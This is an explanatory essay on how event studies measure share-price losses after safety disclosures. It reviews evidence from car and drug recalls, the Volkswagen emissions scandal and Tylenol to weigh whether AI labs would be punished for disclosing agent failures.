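# Do Markets Punish AI Companies for Disclosing Safety Incidents?

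## How share prices are used to measure the cost of bad news

When a company announces that its product has failed or hurt someone, its share price usually falls, and the loss in market value can exceed the cost of fixing the fault. Economists have measured such losses for decades, first after recalls of cars and drugs and later after data breaches. A company has a reason to keep quiet if investors punish the admission itself, but a reason to be open if they mostly punish carelessness or concealment.

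The question now applies to the labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their systems increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent failure occurs when an agent takes steps that neither its developer nor its user intended or allowed. Labs decide much of what the public learns about these failures. At least one lab now has a share price that can react to such news. Anthropic has traded publicly since 19 November 2026, and ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) described it as the first major AI lab to reach the stock market.

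The usual tool for measuring these losses is the event study, which estimates the effect of news on a company's value from the movement of its share price around the announcement. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, explains that if investors price a company sensibly, news about its future profits affects the share price almost at once, whereas the effect on its business might take months or years to observe. The method is old and widely used. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, counted 565 papers reporting event-study results in just five finance journals between 1974 and 2000.

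### The event study, step by step

The researcher starts by identifying the date on which investors first learned the news, then measures the price effect over a period around that date, called the event window. The window normally includes the day after the announcement, because companies often publish after the stock exchange has closed.

Next comes an estimate of what the share would have done anyway. Most studies use the market model, a straight-line relation between the share and the market as a whole:

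expected return = alpha + beta × market return

Alpha is the share's average daily return when the market is flat. Beta is its sensitivity to the market, so a share with a beta of 1.3 tends to move 1.3% when the market moves 1%. Researchers estimate both from earlier prices, typically those from the 120 or 250 trading days before the event window. They exclude the event window itself because the fall they are studying would distort the estimates of normal behaviour.

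The abnormal return for each day is the actual return minus the expected return. The sum of the abnormal returns over the window is the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR.

A hypothetical company worth $200 billion, with an alpha of 0.05% and a beta of 1.3, discloses a serious fault on a day when the whole market is falling.

| | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
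|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of announcement | −1.0% | −1.25% | −4.0% | −2.75% |
| Day after | +0.5% | +0.70% | +0.2% | −0.50% |
| CAR | | | | −3.25% |

A newspaper would report a 4% fall, or $8 billion. In the event study, the loss is 3.25% of $200 billion, or $6.5 billion. This excludes the part of the first day's fall that came from the market, but adds the next day's market recovery, which the shares missed.

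The last step is to check whether the $6.5 billion loss is larger than ordinary noise. Suppose the company's abnormal returns normally have a standard deviation of 2% a day. Over two days, the standard deviation is 2% times the square root of two, or about 2.8%. The CAR is then only 1.15 standard deviations from zero, well short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require. Shares this volatile move by that much, up or down, in roughly one two-day period out of four. The company would have to lose about $11 billion in abnormal value for the result to be statistically significant.

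Researchers average over many events so that the noise in individual shares cancels out. MacKinlay's illustration uses 600 quarterly earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. The 238 that disappointed investors had an average abnormal return of only −0.68% on the day of the announcement, but that was almost seven times its standard error. *Product recalls* (Bernon, Bastl and colleagues, 2018) applies the same method to 296 recalls announced between 2005 and 2014. It reports an average abnormal return of −0.30% on the day before the announcement, −1.34% on the day and −0.23% on the day after, for a CAR of −1.87%. A few very large losses account for much of the average. The median CAR was only −0.22%, and the median loss was $56 million, compared with an average of $363 million.

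Good evidence shows that the basic procedure works in suitable conditions. Brown and Warner (1985), in *Using Daily Stock Returns*, drew 250 random samples of 50 shares and assigned each share a random, fictitious event date. The market-model test falsely detected an effect in 4.4% of samples, close to the intended 5%. When they added an artificial 1% return on the event day, the test detected it in 80.4% of samples. A cruder test, which compared each share with its own past average, detected it in 75.6%.

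A newly listed company has no earlier prices from which to estimate alpha and beta. In such cases, MacKinlay suggests setting alpha to zero and beta to one, which means subtracting the market's return from the share's, but he advises doing this only when necessary. In the invented example, this would change the CAR only slightly, from −3.25% to −3.30%. But on a day when the market fell 6%, it would misstate the abnormal return by about 1.8 percentage points.

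### From lost value to lost reputation

Part of the $6.5 billion fall reflects the direct cost of the incident, which is what the company pays for repairs, refunds, destroyed stock, fines and damages. If investors expect those to come to $1.5 billion, the remaining $5 billion is the reputational penalty.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) treats the remainder as the present value of future cash that the company loses through lower sales and worse terms from lenders, suppliers and other partners. The paper studies 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out. The paper attributes 24.5% of that loss (about 9 percentage points) to the price adjusting to what the company would have been worth with honest accounts, 8.8% (about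 3 points) to expected legal penalties and 66.6% (about 25 points) to lost reputation.

These companies had misled their own investors, which a lab reporting an agent failure has not done, so there is no reason to expect the same proportions. The same method can be applied to AI labs, but it has the same main weakness. Researchers can't observe reputational losses directly, so they attribute to reputation whatever loss they can't otherwise explain, including any direct costs they underestimate. If the lawsuits in the invented example eventually cost $3 billion more than the researcher assumed, and investors expected this, the true reputational penalty was $2 billion, not $5 billion. Karpoff and colleagues offer some evidence that the unexplained loss does reflect reputation, since it was larger at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, the promises that customers and suppliers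 take on trust.

### What happens to rivals

Bad news about one company can also raise or lower its rivals' share prices. If they fall because investors think worse of the whole industry or expect new rules, this is called a contagion effect. A competitive effect is a rise in rivals' share prices that occurs because investors expect customers to switch to them.

Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, give examples of both kinds of movement, which they group together as spillover. In July 2020, the chipmaker Intel disclosed long delays to its next generation of chips. Its shares fell sharply while those of its competitor AMD rose, which is a competitive effect. When US regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug in June 2021, shares rose both in Biogen and in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug. Although this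 was good news, the mechanism is the same as in contagion, because investors treated the decision as information about every drug of that type. AI news can also affect shares in other industries. When Anthropic, which had no listed shares at the time, introduced a tool for legal work in February 2026, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell.

Contagion and competition can also affect a rival at the same time, and its share price reflects only the net effect. If the price stays flat after another lab's agent failure, the failure may not have affected the rival, or investors may expect its gains from new customers to roughly offset its losses from tighter rules.

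Movements in rivals' share prices also distort the measured loss of the company that made the announcement. Many studies, especially those of lawsuits, compare a company's share price with an index of its industry as well as with the market. AMD's rise after Intel's announcement would have lifted such an index, raising Intel's expected return and making its abnormal loss look larger than it was. Contagion makes the loss look smaller, because if a lab's bad news pulls down its whole industry, the index falls too and part of the damage is attributed to the sector. Johannesson and colleagues suggest dropping the affected rivals from the index, using the market alone, or looking at price movements within the day. None of these fully solves the problem for AI companies, because a large enough piece of AI news can move the broad market as well.

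### Where the method goes wrong

Share prices respond only to new information, so a study of price changes on the day of an announcement can seriously understate the cost of news that has already leaked. Suppose a recall will cost a company 5% of its value, and rumours have convinced investors that it is 60% likely. The shares will have lost three of those five percentage points before the announcement, and the study will measure only the other two. In MacKinlay's sample, the shares of companies with disappointing earnings fell by 0.86% over the twenty trading days before the companies reported, more than they fell on the day itself.

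A longer window can capture price movements caused by leaks before an announcement, but it makes effects harder to detect. When Brown and Warner placed their artificial 1% return somewhere within eleven days instead of on a known day, the detection rate fell from 80.4% to 13.2%. Early price movements also don't always come from leaks. In *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) re-examined the rise in share prices before companies join the S&P 500, which many had attributed to traders acting early. The rise disappeared once they compared the shares with a better-matched set of other shares.

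Other news on the same day can hide the event's effect on the share price. Bernon and colleagues excluded recalls that companies had mentioned in their earnings announcements, and any with another recall inside the window. A study of hundreds of recalls can drop such cases, but a study of one lab's single disclosure has no others to use. Large swings in the wider market also make the estimate less reliable, because they turn a small error in beta into a large error in the expected return. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu revisited a well-known estimate of what political connections were worth to financial companies when the incoming US Treasury Secretary was announced in 2008, during the financial crisis. The original effect was large, but it vanished when they used a better-matched comparison.

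The number of events matters just as much. MacKinlay calculated that, when each share's noise is 2%, a test would detect a true effect of 1% in 8% of cases with one company, 61% with twenty and 94% with fifty. The one-company test is close to worthless, because it would find an effect 5% of the time even if there were none. He concludes that tests on a single event are unlikely to be useful, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu treat estimates for single companies as case studies.

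Studying many companies helps less if the event happens to all of them on the same day, because anything else that happened that day could also have moved all their share prices. Brown and Warner assigned the same event date to every share in a sample, then ran a test that ignored the market's movement and treated the shares as independent. The test found a nonexistent effect 25.2% of the time. Adjusting for the market's movement with the market model reduced this to 8%. Such clustering is a particular concern in studies of data breaches.

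Finally, a real loss may be too small to detect in the share price of a very large company. At the valuation reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), an incident that destroys $1 billion of value would move the share price by less than 0.07%. Big companies tend to have steadier shares. Kothari and Warner found that the least volatile tenth of American shares between 1990 and 2002 had a daily standard deviation of about 1.4%, against 5.3% for the average share. But even at 1.4%, a $1.5 trillion company would have to suffer an abnormal loss of roughly $41 billion in one day before a test on that event alone could distinguish it from noise, and a newly listed company's shares are unlikely to be that stable. A flat price after a disclosure is therefore weak evidence that the disclosure cost nothing.

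### The cost of the incident and the cost of disclosing it

Even if the $6.5 billion were exactly right, it would combine the harm the incident would have done to the company anyway with any harm from announcing it, so it would not measure the cost of disclosure alone. On the evening before the announcement, the fault already existed and some of the damage was already going to happen, but the share price did not reflect this because investors did not know about the fault.

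Separating the cost of the incident from the cost of disclosing it requires a comparison with the same incident under different handling. Suppose the invented company would have lost $3 billion if it had kept quiet and never been found out, because it would still have paid for repairs and lost some customers who ran into the fault themselves. Suppose it would have lost $9 billion if a journalist had exposed the fault first. The $6.5 billion loss after disclosure is then $3.5 billion more than the loss from successful silence and $2.5 billion less than the loss from exposure. That $2.5 billion is the concealment penalty, the extra loss a company suffers when others reveal an incident it had kept quiet. An event study of the disclosure measures only the $6.5 billion, not the $3 billion and $9 billion needed to interpret it.

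In the accounting cases, nearly a quarter of the loss that Karpoff and colleagues measured was the share price returning to where it would have been with honest accounts. Shareholders felt this as a loss, but it removed a gain that should never have existed, so it would be a mistake to count it as a punishment for the truth coming out.

Researchers cannot observe the same incident both with and without voluntary disclosure, so they compare companies that came forward with companies that held back. Bernon and colleagues sorted most of their recalls this way. The 98 proactive recalls, in which the company acted before consumers reported harm, had an average CAR of −1.1%. The 136 passive ones, in which the company delayed or shifted the blame, averaged −2.5%. This difference does not show that investors reward candour, because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.37) and the two groups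 may not have had equally serious faults. Passive recalls often follow injuries or deaths, and severity has a large effect of its own. Recalls over faults that could kill or severely injure had an average CAR of −6.7%, against −0.5% for those that posed no likely danger. Kothari and Warner point out more generally that companies partly choose their own events, using information outsiders lack. If companies volunteered their mild faults and concealed their serious ones, the same pattern would appear even if investors did not reward honesty.

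## Car recalls

When a carmaker discovers a safety defect, it tells the owners and usually repairs the fault for free. Either the maker or the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, can start a recall. Car recalls suit event studies because they are common and the repair bill is fairly easy to estimate. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) studied car and drug recalls and found that shareholders lost far more than the direct costs. Three years later, other researchers reanalyzed the car data, and most of the estimated loss disappeared. The dispute still matters because economists have continued to build on the original figure.

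### The original estimate

Investors half expect car recalls, so the fall on the day understates the loss, as it does when news has leaked. The FTC's *Consumer Protection Conference* (1984), the proceedings of a meeting at the US Federal Trade Commission, contains an early version of Jarrell and Peltzman's paper with a correction for this. Suppose a recall would cost shareholders an amount K, and investors think there is a probability p that one will happen in the coming month. The share price at the start of the month already includes an expected loss of pK. If the recall happens, the price falls by the rest, (1 − p)K. If it doesn't, the price rises by pK, because shareholders have escaped a loss that the price had partly allowed for. The full cost is the gap between the two outcomes:

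K = (1 − p)K + pK

If a recall costs a company $100 million (K) and has a 10% chance of happening in any month (p), the company loses $90 million of value in a month with a recall and gains $10 million in a month without one. Measuring only the fall would miss a tenth of the cost, so the plan for cars was to compare periods with and without recalls.

*The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior* (Bromiley and Marcus, 1989) describes how Jarrell and Peltzman did this in their published paper. They put p at 10% because the makers averaged two or three major recalls a year, or about one in every ten two-week periods. The correction made little difference to the results. If the *Wall Street Journal* had reported a serious defect before the recall, they tried to date the event from that first story. They counted a recall as major if it was large for its maker, with thresholds of more than 50,000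 cars at General Motors, 20,000 at Ford and 10,000 at Chrysler.

Later accounts differ on the size of the sample. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, an undergraduate thesis (Stephan, 2018), puts it at 63 car recalls from 1975 to 1981, but Bromiley and Marcus describe a period from 1967 to 1981. At two or three major recalls a year per maker, three makers would have had at least 90 over those fifteen years, so the 63 were probably only part of the data.

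Bromiley and Marcus found an average abnormal return of −0.81% from the day before the announcement to the day after. Stephan found an average of −2.48% over the eleven days centred on the announcement. Jarrell and Peltzman found a significant loss in every window they tried, with larger losses in wider windows. Investors may have needed several days to learn how serious each defect was, or the wider windows may have included other bad news.

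The FTC version measures the direct cost of a car recall as the cost of repairing the vehicles, which is small per car. For Ford's 1978 recall of 1.5 million Pintos, small cars with a dangerous fuel tank, Bromiley and Marcus put the cost of notices, parts and labour at $33 million to $43 million in 1981 dollars, or $22 to $29 a car. The average is low partly because more than 30% of owners who receive a notice never bring the car in. Stephan writes that Jarrell and Peltzman instead used the full market value of each car, but this is hard to believe. At $6,500 a car, a recall of 50,000 Fords would have had a direct cost of $325 million, and a loss twelve times as large would have wiped out nearly all of Ford's market value in January 1981.

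Jarrell and Peltzman's paper became known for its estimate of how much value firms lose after a recall. *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) summarises that estimate as twelve times the recall's direct costs. The loss beyond direct costs includes more than a reputational penalty, since direct costs leave out damages paid to injured drivers. Even so, the gap was wide enough for Jarrell and Peltzman to suggest that shareholders might be losing more than the defects cost society.

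They also found that rivals suffered substantial losses when a competitor recalled its cars, as drug makers' rivals did after drug recalls. This contagion effect is surprising because a buyer put off by a faulty Ford might be expected to consider a Chevrolet. Investors may have suspected that other makers' cars had similar faults, or expected the regulator to look at those makers next.

### What the reexamination changed

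Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the same recalls in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. According to Stephan, they reclassified some of the original data and kept only recalls with no other recall within 120 days. This cut the sample from 63 recalls to 29. The average abnormal return over eleven days shrank from −2.48% to −0.31%, which was not statistically significant. Only one of the 29 recalls had a significant effect of its own, and rivals showed no significant loss.

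Overlapping recalls can inflate an average because the study counts the same fall more than once. Suppose General Motors announces one recall on a Monday and another the following Monday, and its share price falls 1% because of each. An eleven-day window around either date contains both announcements, so the study records two losses of 2%. Wider windows include more overlaps, which would help explain why the original losses grew as the window widened.

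But double counting probably can't explain the whole change. If Stephan's two averages come from the same set of 63 recalls and the reclassification mattered little, the 34 recalls that Hoffer and colleagues dropped must have had an average loss of about 4.3%, far more than twice the loss on the recalls they kept. Some of the dropped recalls may have been part of a run of failures at a company in serious trouble, which investors may have had good reason to value less. Dropping them makes the estimate cleaner but could also remove the cases in which reputation suffered most.

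The smaller sample also gives a less precise estimate. If a carmaker's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, an average over 29 eleven-day windows has a margin of error of about ±1.8 percentage points. An estimate of −0.31% would then be hard to reconcile with a true loss of 2.48%, but consistent with a loss of 1%. Hoffer and colleagues gave good reasons to doubt the large loss, but they did not show that the loss was zero.

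### Larger and later samples

Bromiley and Marcus used a different method to isolate surprises. They collected 147 major recalls from four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983, then kept the 91 that the *Wall Street Journal* had not warned of in the previous year. The average abnormal return over the day before the announcement and the day itself was −0.64%, close to Jarrell and Peltzman's three-day figure. About a week later, the shares had an abnormal return of 1.11% over two days, which more than erased the loss. Bromiley and Marcus thought investors might have overreacted at first, but acknowledged that the rebound might have been due to chance. Their method compared each share's return with its own past average and did not adjust for market movements, so a rising market could have contributed to the rebound.

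Nearly all the reliable evidence of a loss in Bromiley and Marcus's sample comes from 1977 and 1978, when the average over the two days was −1.46%. In those years the regulator was enforcing the recall rules vigorously, Chrysler was nearing bankruptcy and the Pinto was in the news. No other period shows a significant loss. Jarrell and Peltzman's data included the same two years, which may account for much of their average. It was also very hard to tell how an individual recall affected the share price. The shares rose in about 40% of cases, and on 64% of the recall days the newspaper carried another story about the same company. Bromiley and Marcus concluded that share prices were not a dependable deterrent to selling defective cars.

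Barber and Darrough (1996), in *Product Reliability and Firm Value*, extended the period to 1973–1992 and added Honda, Nissan and Toyota to the three big American makers. UC Davis' *Study Says Japanese Cars Have More Reliability Than U.S. Cars* summarises the results. The American companies recalled 44% to 50% of the cars they sold, against 21% to 37% for the Japanese, and the gap did not narrow in the second decade. On average, shareholders suffered notable losses from recalls, which supports Jarrell and Peltzman's finding of a loss, though not necessarily their estimate of its size.

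Rupp (2004), in *The Attributes of a Costly Recall*, used recalls from 1973 to 1998 to find which kinds hurt shareholders most. Rupp adjusted for how surprising each recall was, as Jarrell and Peltzman had done, and controlled for industry effects with an equally weighted index of car shares. Rupp concluded that the indirect costs of a recall are "likely larger" than the direct ones, a much weaker claim than twelve to one. The index may partly explain the difference, because if a recall also lowered other carmakers' share prices, measuring against them would hide some of the damage.

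Stephan's own sample is larger than those in the original dispute, with 201 recalls of at least 250,000 vehicles each between 1980 and 2016. The average abnormal return was +0.3% over eleven days and −0.07% over the day of the recall and the day after. Neither figure differed significantly from zero, and returns were no worse for recalls during recessions than for recalls during expansions. Judging by the reported test statistics, an average two-day loss of more than about 0.4% is unlikely.

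Stephan suggests that investors now expect recalls and that companies have become better at handling them. Mistimed events could also have pushed the average towards zero, because the thesis takes its dates from the regulator's records, and a formal notification can come after investors have heard the news. Share-price reactions also varied a good deal. Of the 201 recalls, 26 moved the share price significantly over five days, when chance alone would produce about ten.

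| Study | Recalls | Window (recall = day 0) | Average abnormal return | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | sources differ | −1 to +1 | −0.81% | yes |
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63, by Stephan's count | −5 to +5 | −2.48% | yes |
| Hoffer and colleagues | 29 | −5 to +5 | −0.31% | no |
| Bromiley and Marcus | 91 | −1 to 0 | −0.64% | yes |
| Stephan | 201 | −5 to +5 | +0.30% | no |
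| Stephan | 201 | 0 to +1 | −0.07% | no |

A share price can recover or keep falling long after an eleven-day window closes. In *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls*, Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017) followed 280 car recalls from 2005 to 2015, measuring both short-term abnormal returns and the longer-term performance of portfolios of the makers' shares. A Marketing Science Institute summary, *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, reports that makers best protected their long-term value when they started the recall voluntarily, worked to put things right afterwards and showed commitment to the brand.

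This may reflect which recalls carmakers volunteer rather than a reward for candour. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who initiates recalls and who cares?*, studied the six largest carmakers from 1980 to 1998 and found that the companies were more likely to start inexpensive recalls, while the regulator tended to start larger recalls and those at financially weak companies. That pattern would make voluntary recalls look better. But the regulator's recalls also involved less hazardous defects, which would bias the comparison the other way. It is unclear which bias is larger.

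*Can Recalls be Painless?* (Pupovac, 2019) found that suppliers lose value on the day of a large recall even when their own parts are not at fault. In June 2014, General Motors recalled 8.4 million cars, many with potentially faulty ignition systems. Federal Mogul, a supplier that had not made the suspect parts, had an abnormal return of −2.63%, while Delphi, a supplier of similar size, had one of +0.14%. Delphi had fully disclosed its dependence on General Motors in its annual report, and Federal Mogul had not. The same pattern held across the paper's sample. A plausible explanation is that investors assume the worst about an exposure they can't measure.

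### How a reputation could build between recalls

Jovanovic's model explains why a recall might cost so much more than the repair. Buyers in the model can't judge quality before they pay, so they pay according to how much care they expect the company to take. Care is expensive, and a level of care x costs the company x²/2. It also makes defects less likely, because defects arrive at a rate of λ − x, where λ is the rate for a company that takes no care at all. When a defect appears, the company has to compensate its customers by an amount c. Buyers also start treating it like a newcomer, so its value drops from v to k, the cost of setting up a new company. The total loss from a recall is

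(v − k) + c

where v − k is the lost reputation and c is the direct cost. One more unit of care reduces the rate of defects by one unit and so saves this whole amount, while the extra cost of that unit is x. The company therefore takes more care until the two are equal:

x = (v − k) + c

Immediately after a recall, the company has no reputation left. Its value is k, and it takes only as much care as the compensation bill justifies. As time passes without another defect, buyers expect more care and pay more. The company then has more to lose, so it takes more care, as buyers expected. The risk of a recall keeps falling as the clean record lengthens, though it never reaches zero. The next recall wipes out the reputation the company has rebuilt, so a recall costs the company more the longer it has gone without one.

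Jovanovic estimated the model with data on transport equipment makers from 1978 to 2007 and concluded that reputation accounted for 8.3% of their value. Even a penalty of twelve times the direct cost left companies taking too little care. Welfare reached only 26% of the level possible if buyers could specify the level of care in a contract. Jovanovic proposes closing the gap with a tax on recalls and a subsidy for production.

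The falling risk applies to a single company between recalls, not to the industry as a whole. Gao, Xie and colleagues cite official figures showing that the average number of US car recalls rose from 339 a year in 1994–2003 to 599 a year in 2004–2013. Some evidence is also hard to reconcile with the model's assumption that companies relax after a recall because they have lost their reason to be careful. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, by Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, studied 27 carmakers between 1995 and 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer later injuries and recalls, partly because the cars became more reliable.

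The 8.3% figure depends heavily on Jarrell and Peltzman's estimate. Jovanovic fits the model to the timing of recalls while requiring the loss in value to be twelve times the direct cost, the multiple Jarrell and Peltzman found. Hoffer and colleagues found an average loss one-eighth as large. With the same direct costs, the multiple would fall from 12 to 1.5, and the reputational part of the loss would fall from eleven times the direct cost to half of it. The model's logic would still hold, since any reputational loss gives a company some reason to protect a clean record, but the estimated value of reputation would probably be much smaller.

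The timing of recalls offers some independent support, because it doesn't come from share prices, but it too has another explanation. If some makers are more careless than others, the ones that have gone a long time without a recall will mostly be the careful ones, so the risk of a recall will appear to fall with time even if no company changes its behaviour. The model assumes that companies don't differ in this way, yet Barber and Darrough found large and lasting differences between American and Japanese makers.

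The model also leaves out concealment, since every defect in it becomes public as soon as it occurs. If companies could hide defects, the one with the longest clean record would have the strongest incentive to do so, because it would have the most reputation to lose.

### Volkswagen and exposure by others

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had hidden its diesel cars' excess emissions with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Outside researchers had measured the excess emissions on the road, and Volkswagen had spent more than a year offering other explanations. Its shares lost about a third of their value in the two trading days after the announcement.

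Volkswagen's fall was much larger than any average in the table. The company had broken the law on purpose, and investors had to allow for fines, lawsuits and the cost of repairing or buying back the cars. Volkswagen would have owed much of that money even if it had confessed, so the difference doesn't measure the penalty for concealment. The accounting cases that Karpoff and colleagues studied are a better comparison, because those companies had also deceived people deliberately. They lost 38% of their value on average.

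The effect on other German makers is easier to measure because they had not been accused of the same thing. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) compares the change in their US sales after the scandal with the change in other makers' sales, and combines this with a statistical model of what car buyers want. It estimates that the scandal reduced the value consumers placed on these German makers' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and cut their annual sales by 34.6%. Internet searches and the tone of Twitter posts also pointed to damaged reputations.

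An earlier version of Bachmann and colleagues' study estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost sales of about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. It attributed most of the decline to damaged reputation and some to a general move away from diesel. Some buyers who abandoned Volkswagen chose another German car, but this offset only part of the loss. Because these estimates measure sales rather than share prices, they avoid the problem of overlapping recalls that undermined Jarrell and Peltzman's finding on rivals. However, they come from a single scandal and from companies that had long relied on the same national reputation for engineering.

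The evidence supports an average loss of less than 1% of market value around the announcement of an ordinary car recall, and perhaps almost nothing in recent decades. Investors have seen thousands of recalls and know roughly what the next one will cost, so they learn little about the company from a typical announcement. They learned far more about Volkswagen's cars and management when its deception was exposed, and the exposure also changed buyers' opinions of carmakers that had not taken part. AI labs have no comparable history of routinely announcing agent failures, so investors have more to learn from each disclosure.

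## Drug recalls and withdrawals

A drug maker has to take back a defective medicine, whereas a carmaker can usually repair a defective car. In a recall, the company removes faulty stock, such as contaminated or mislabelled batches, and can keep selling the drug. In a withdrawal, it stops selling the drug altogether, usually because the drug itself is too dangerous. The cost ranges from a few destroyed bottles to all the future profit from a best-selling medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervises recalls, but companies have considerable discretion over when to start one.

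Jarrell and Peltzman found that drug makers, like carmakers, lost far more than the direct costs of a recall, and that their rivals lost too. Hoffer and colleagues re-examined only the car data, so their critique neither confirms nor refutes the drug results. It is also unclear what the extra loss consisted of. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2013) note in *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* that Jarrell and Peltzman suggested lower sales, higher quality costs and lost political influence as possibilities, but left the question to later researchers. Maloney (1999) adds in *Brand Names* that a company may lose goodwill among its distributors and agents, even if its customers keep paying as much as before.

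### The Tylenol poisonings

The most famous drug recall began on 30 September 1982, when Johnson & Johnson learned that people in the Chicago area had died after taking Tylenol, its leading painkiller. Someone had put cyanide in the capsules, killing seven people. *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982) reports that by early the next morning the company had good evidence that the tampering had happened in Chicago, because the poisoned capsules came from two factories. Its chairman, James Burke, still wanted a national recall. The FBI objected that a recall would show the poisoner that one person could force a major corporation to give in, and the FDA feared that it would cause more alarm than it relieved. The FDA changed its mind after an apparent copycat poisoning in California. Five days after the first reports, Johnson & Johnson recalled all Tylenol capsules, about 31 million bottles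 with a retail value of over $100 million.

Johnson & Johnson's shares closed at 46⅛ the night before the news, fell seven points (about 15%) within a few days, and then settled in the low 40s. *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain, 1992) puts the loss much higher, at about 29% of the company's value, or $2.31 billion. Both figures may be right, because American shares rose strongly that October and Johnson & Johnson fell further behind the market even while its own share price held steady.

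The direct cost was small by comparison. The company estimated that the recall would cost $100 million before tax, and Time's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983) put the after-tax cost at $50 million. The loss Dowdell and colleagues measured was 46 times the after-tax figure. Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, also found that the loss far exceeded the direct costs, even after allowing for losses that other painkiller makers shared. Mitchell concluded that much of the remainder was damage to the brand's value.

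A rough calculation suggests that the measured loss of $2.31 billion was larger than the value of the entire Tylenol brand. Tylenol supplied 17% of Johnson & Johnson's net income in 1981, according to Fortune (2024). If investors valued those profits like the rest of the company's, Tylenol was worth about $1.35 billion of the company's roughly $8 billion market value. Investors may have valued Tylenol more highly than that because it was growing fast, and its managers expected its share of the painkiller market to rise from 35% to over 50% by 1986. They may also have feared for Johnson & Johnson's other products. In company surveys, fewer than 1% of consumers had known before the poisonings that Johnson & Johnson owned Tylenol, and more than 47% knew afterwards. The estimate may also include losses unrelated to the poisonings.

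Mitchell saw the case as support for Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler's 1981 theory. In that theory, as in Jovanovic's later model, customers who can't check quality pay extra for a good reputation. Maloney explains that this premium has to be worth more to the company than the one-off saving from secretly selling a worse product. For example, a brand that earns an extra $10 million a year is worth $100 million at a discount rate of 10%, so its owner would not risk losing it for a one-off saving of $60 million.

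The theory explains why customers would punish a company for cutting corners, but Johnson & Johnson had not cut corners. Its customers avoided Tylenol because they saw a danger, not because they blamed the company. In the company's surveys, 87% of Tylenol users said that the maker was not responsible for the deaths, but 61% said that they were unlikely to buy the capsules again, and 50% said the same about the tablets, which had not killed anyone.

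Fault seems to have mattered more to investors after plane crashes. Maloney reports that joint work with Mitchell found that airlines lost substantial value after crashes that were arguably their fault, and little or nothing after others. Insurers also raised rates only after the at-fault crashes. Passengers learn little about an airline's next flight from an accident it did not cause, whereas a poisoner who had attacked Tylenol once could do so again. Tylenol was in fact poisoned again in 1986. Of the later poisonings that Mitchell examined, only that one was associated with significant stock-market losses. The other painkillers involved had much less valuable brands.

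### Did the recall pay for itself?

Fortune repeats the common view that the company's response "set the standard for an ethical corporate response". People often add that it was good business, and the recovery in sales partly supports them. According to Time, Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 7% and was back to nearly 29% a year later. The company began returning the capsules to shops within ten weeks, in triple-sealed packages, and gave away 80 million coupons worth $2.50 each. Its sales staff made a million calls on doctors and pharmacists.

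If the whole brand was worth $1.35 billion at a market share of 35%, then regaining 22 percentage points was worth about $850 million. The recall cost $50 million after tax, so it would have paid for itself by producing only 6% of the recovery. Including the coupons at their full face value of $200 million, the recall and coupons together would have had to produce about 30%. This assumes that the regained sales were as profitable as the old ones, which is generous because Tylenol now faced stiffer competition. But the margin is wide enough that the recall still looks like a sensible investment.

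Maloney writes that a year's advertising to restore Tylenol cost about as much as the stock-market loss. The two should not be added together, because investors who expected an expensive rescue would already have marked the shares down for it. The comparison is hard to reconcile with Dowdell and colleagues' estimate that the loss was $2.31 billion. Spending that much on advertising would have used about 40% of Johnson & Johnson's annual sales to rescue a product it had expected to bring in half a billion dollars in 1983. Either Maloney had a much smaller loss in mind or the comparison is wrong.

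Shareholders still lost heavily in the weeks after the poisonings, although the brand's recovery probably offset some of those losses later. Many advertising executives had thought the brand would never recover, so its success would probably have lifted the share price. An event study that ends within weeks of the poisonings would miss such a gain, and it can't show how Johnson & Johnson would have fared if the capsules had stayed on sale.

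The Tylenol case is weaker evidence about admitting a fault that nobody else has found. The medical examiner had already reported the deaths, so Johnson & Johnson could not keep quiet, and openness helped it show that it was innocent. The closest it came to an awkward admission was on the second day. The company had denied using cyanide on the premises, then learned that a laboratory next to the factory used it to test raw materials, and told the press the next morning. Moore judged that this caused only brief embarrassment. Burke acknowledged that the decisions would have been much tougher if Tylenol had been a separate company, without a large parent to absorb the cost.

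### Fear of similar drugs or fear of new rules

American Home Products ran its factories around the clock to make more Anacin-3, a Tylenol rival with the same active ingredient. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*, the makers of Anacin-3 and Datril, another competitor, reported gaining some ground.

Dowdell and colleagues nonetheless found that 28 other drug companies lost an average of $310 million each in market value. Their combined loss of $8.68 billion was almost four times Johnson & Johnson's own. The fall came around the later proceedings that led to strict packaging rules for over-the-counter medicines, not at the time of the poisonings. This timing suggests that the rules caused it.

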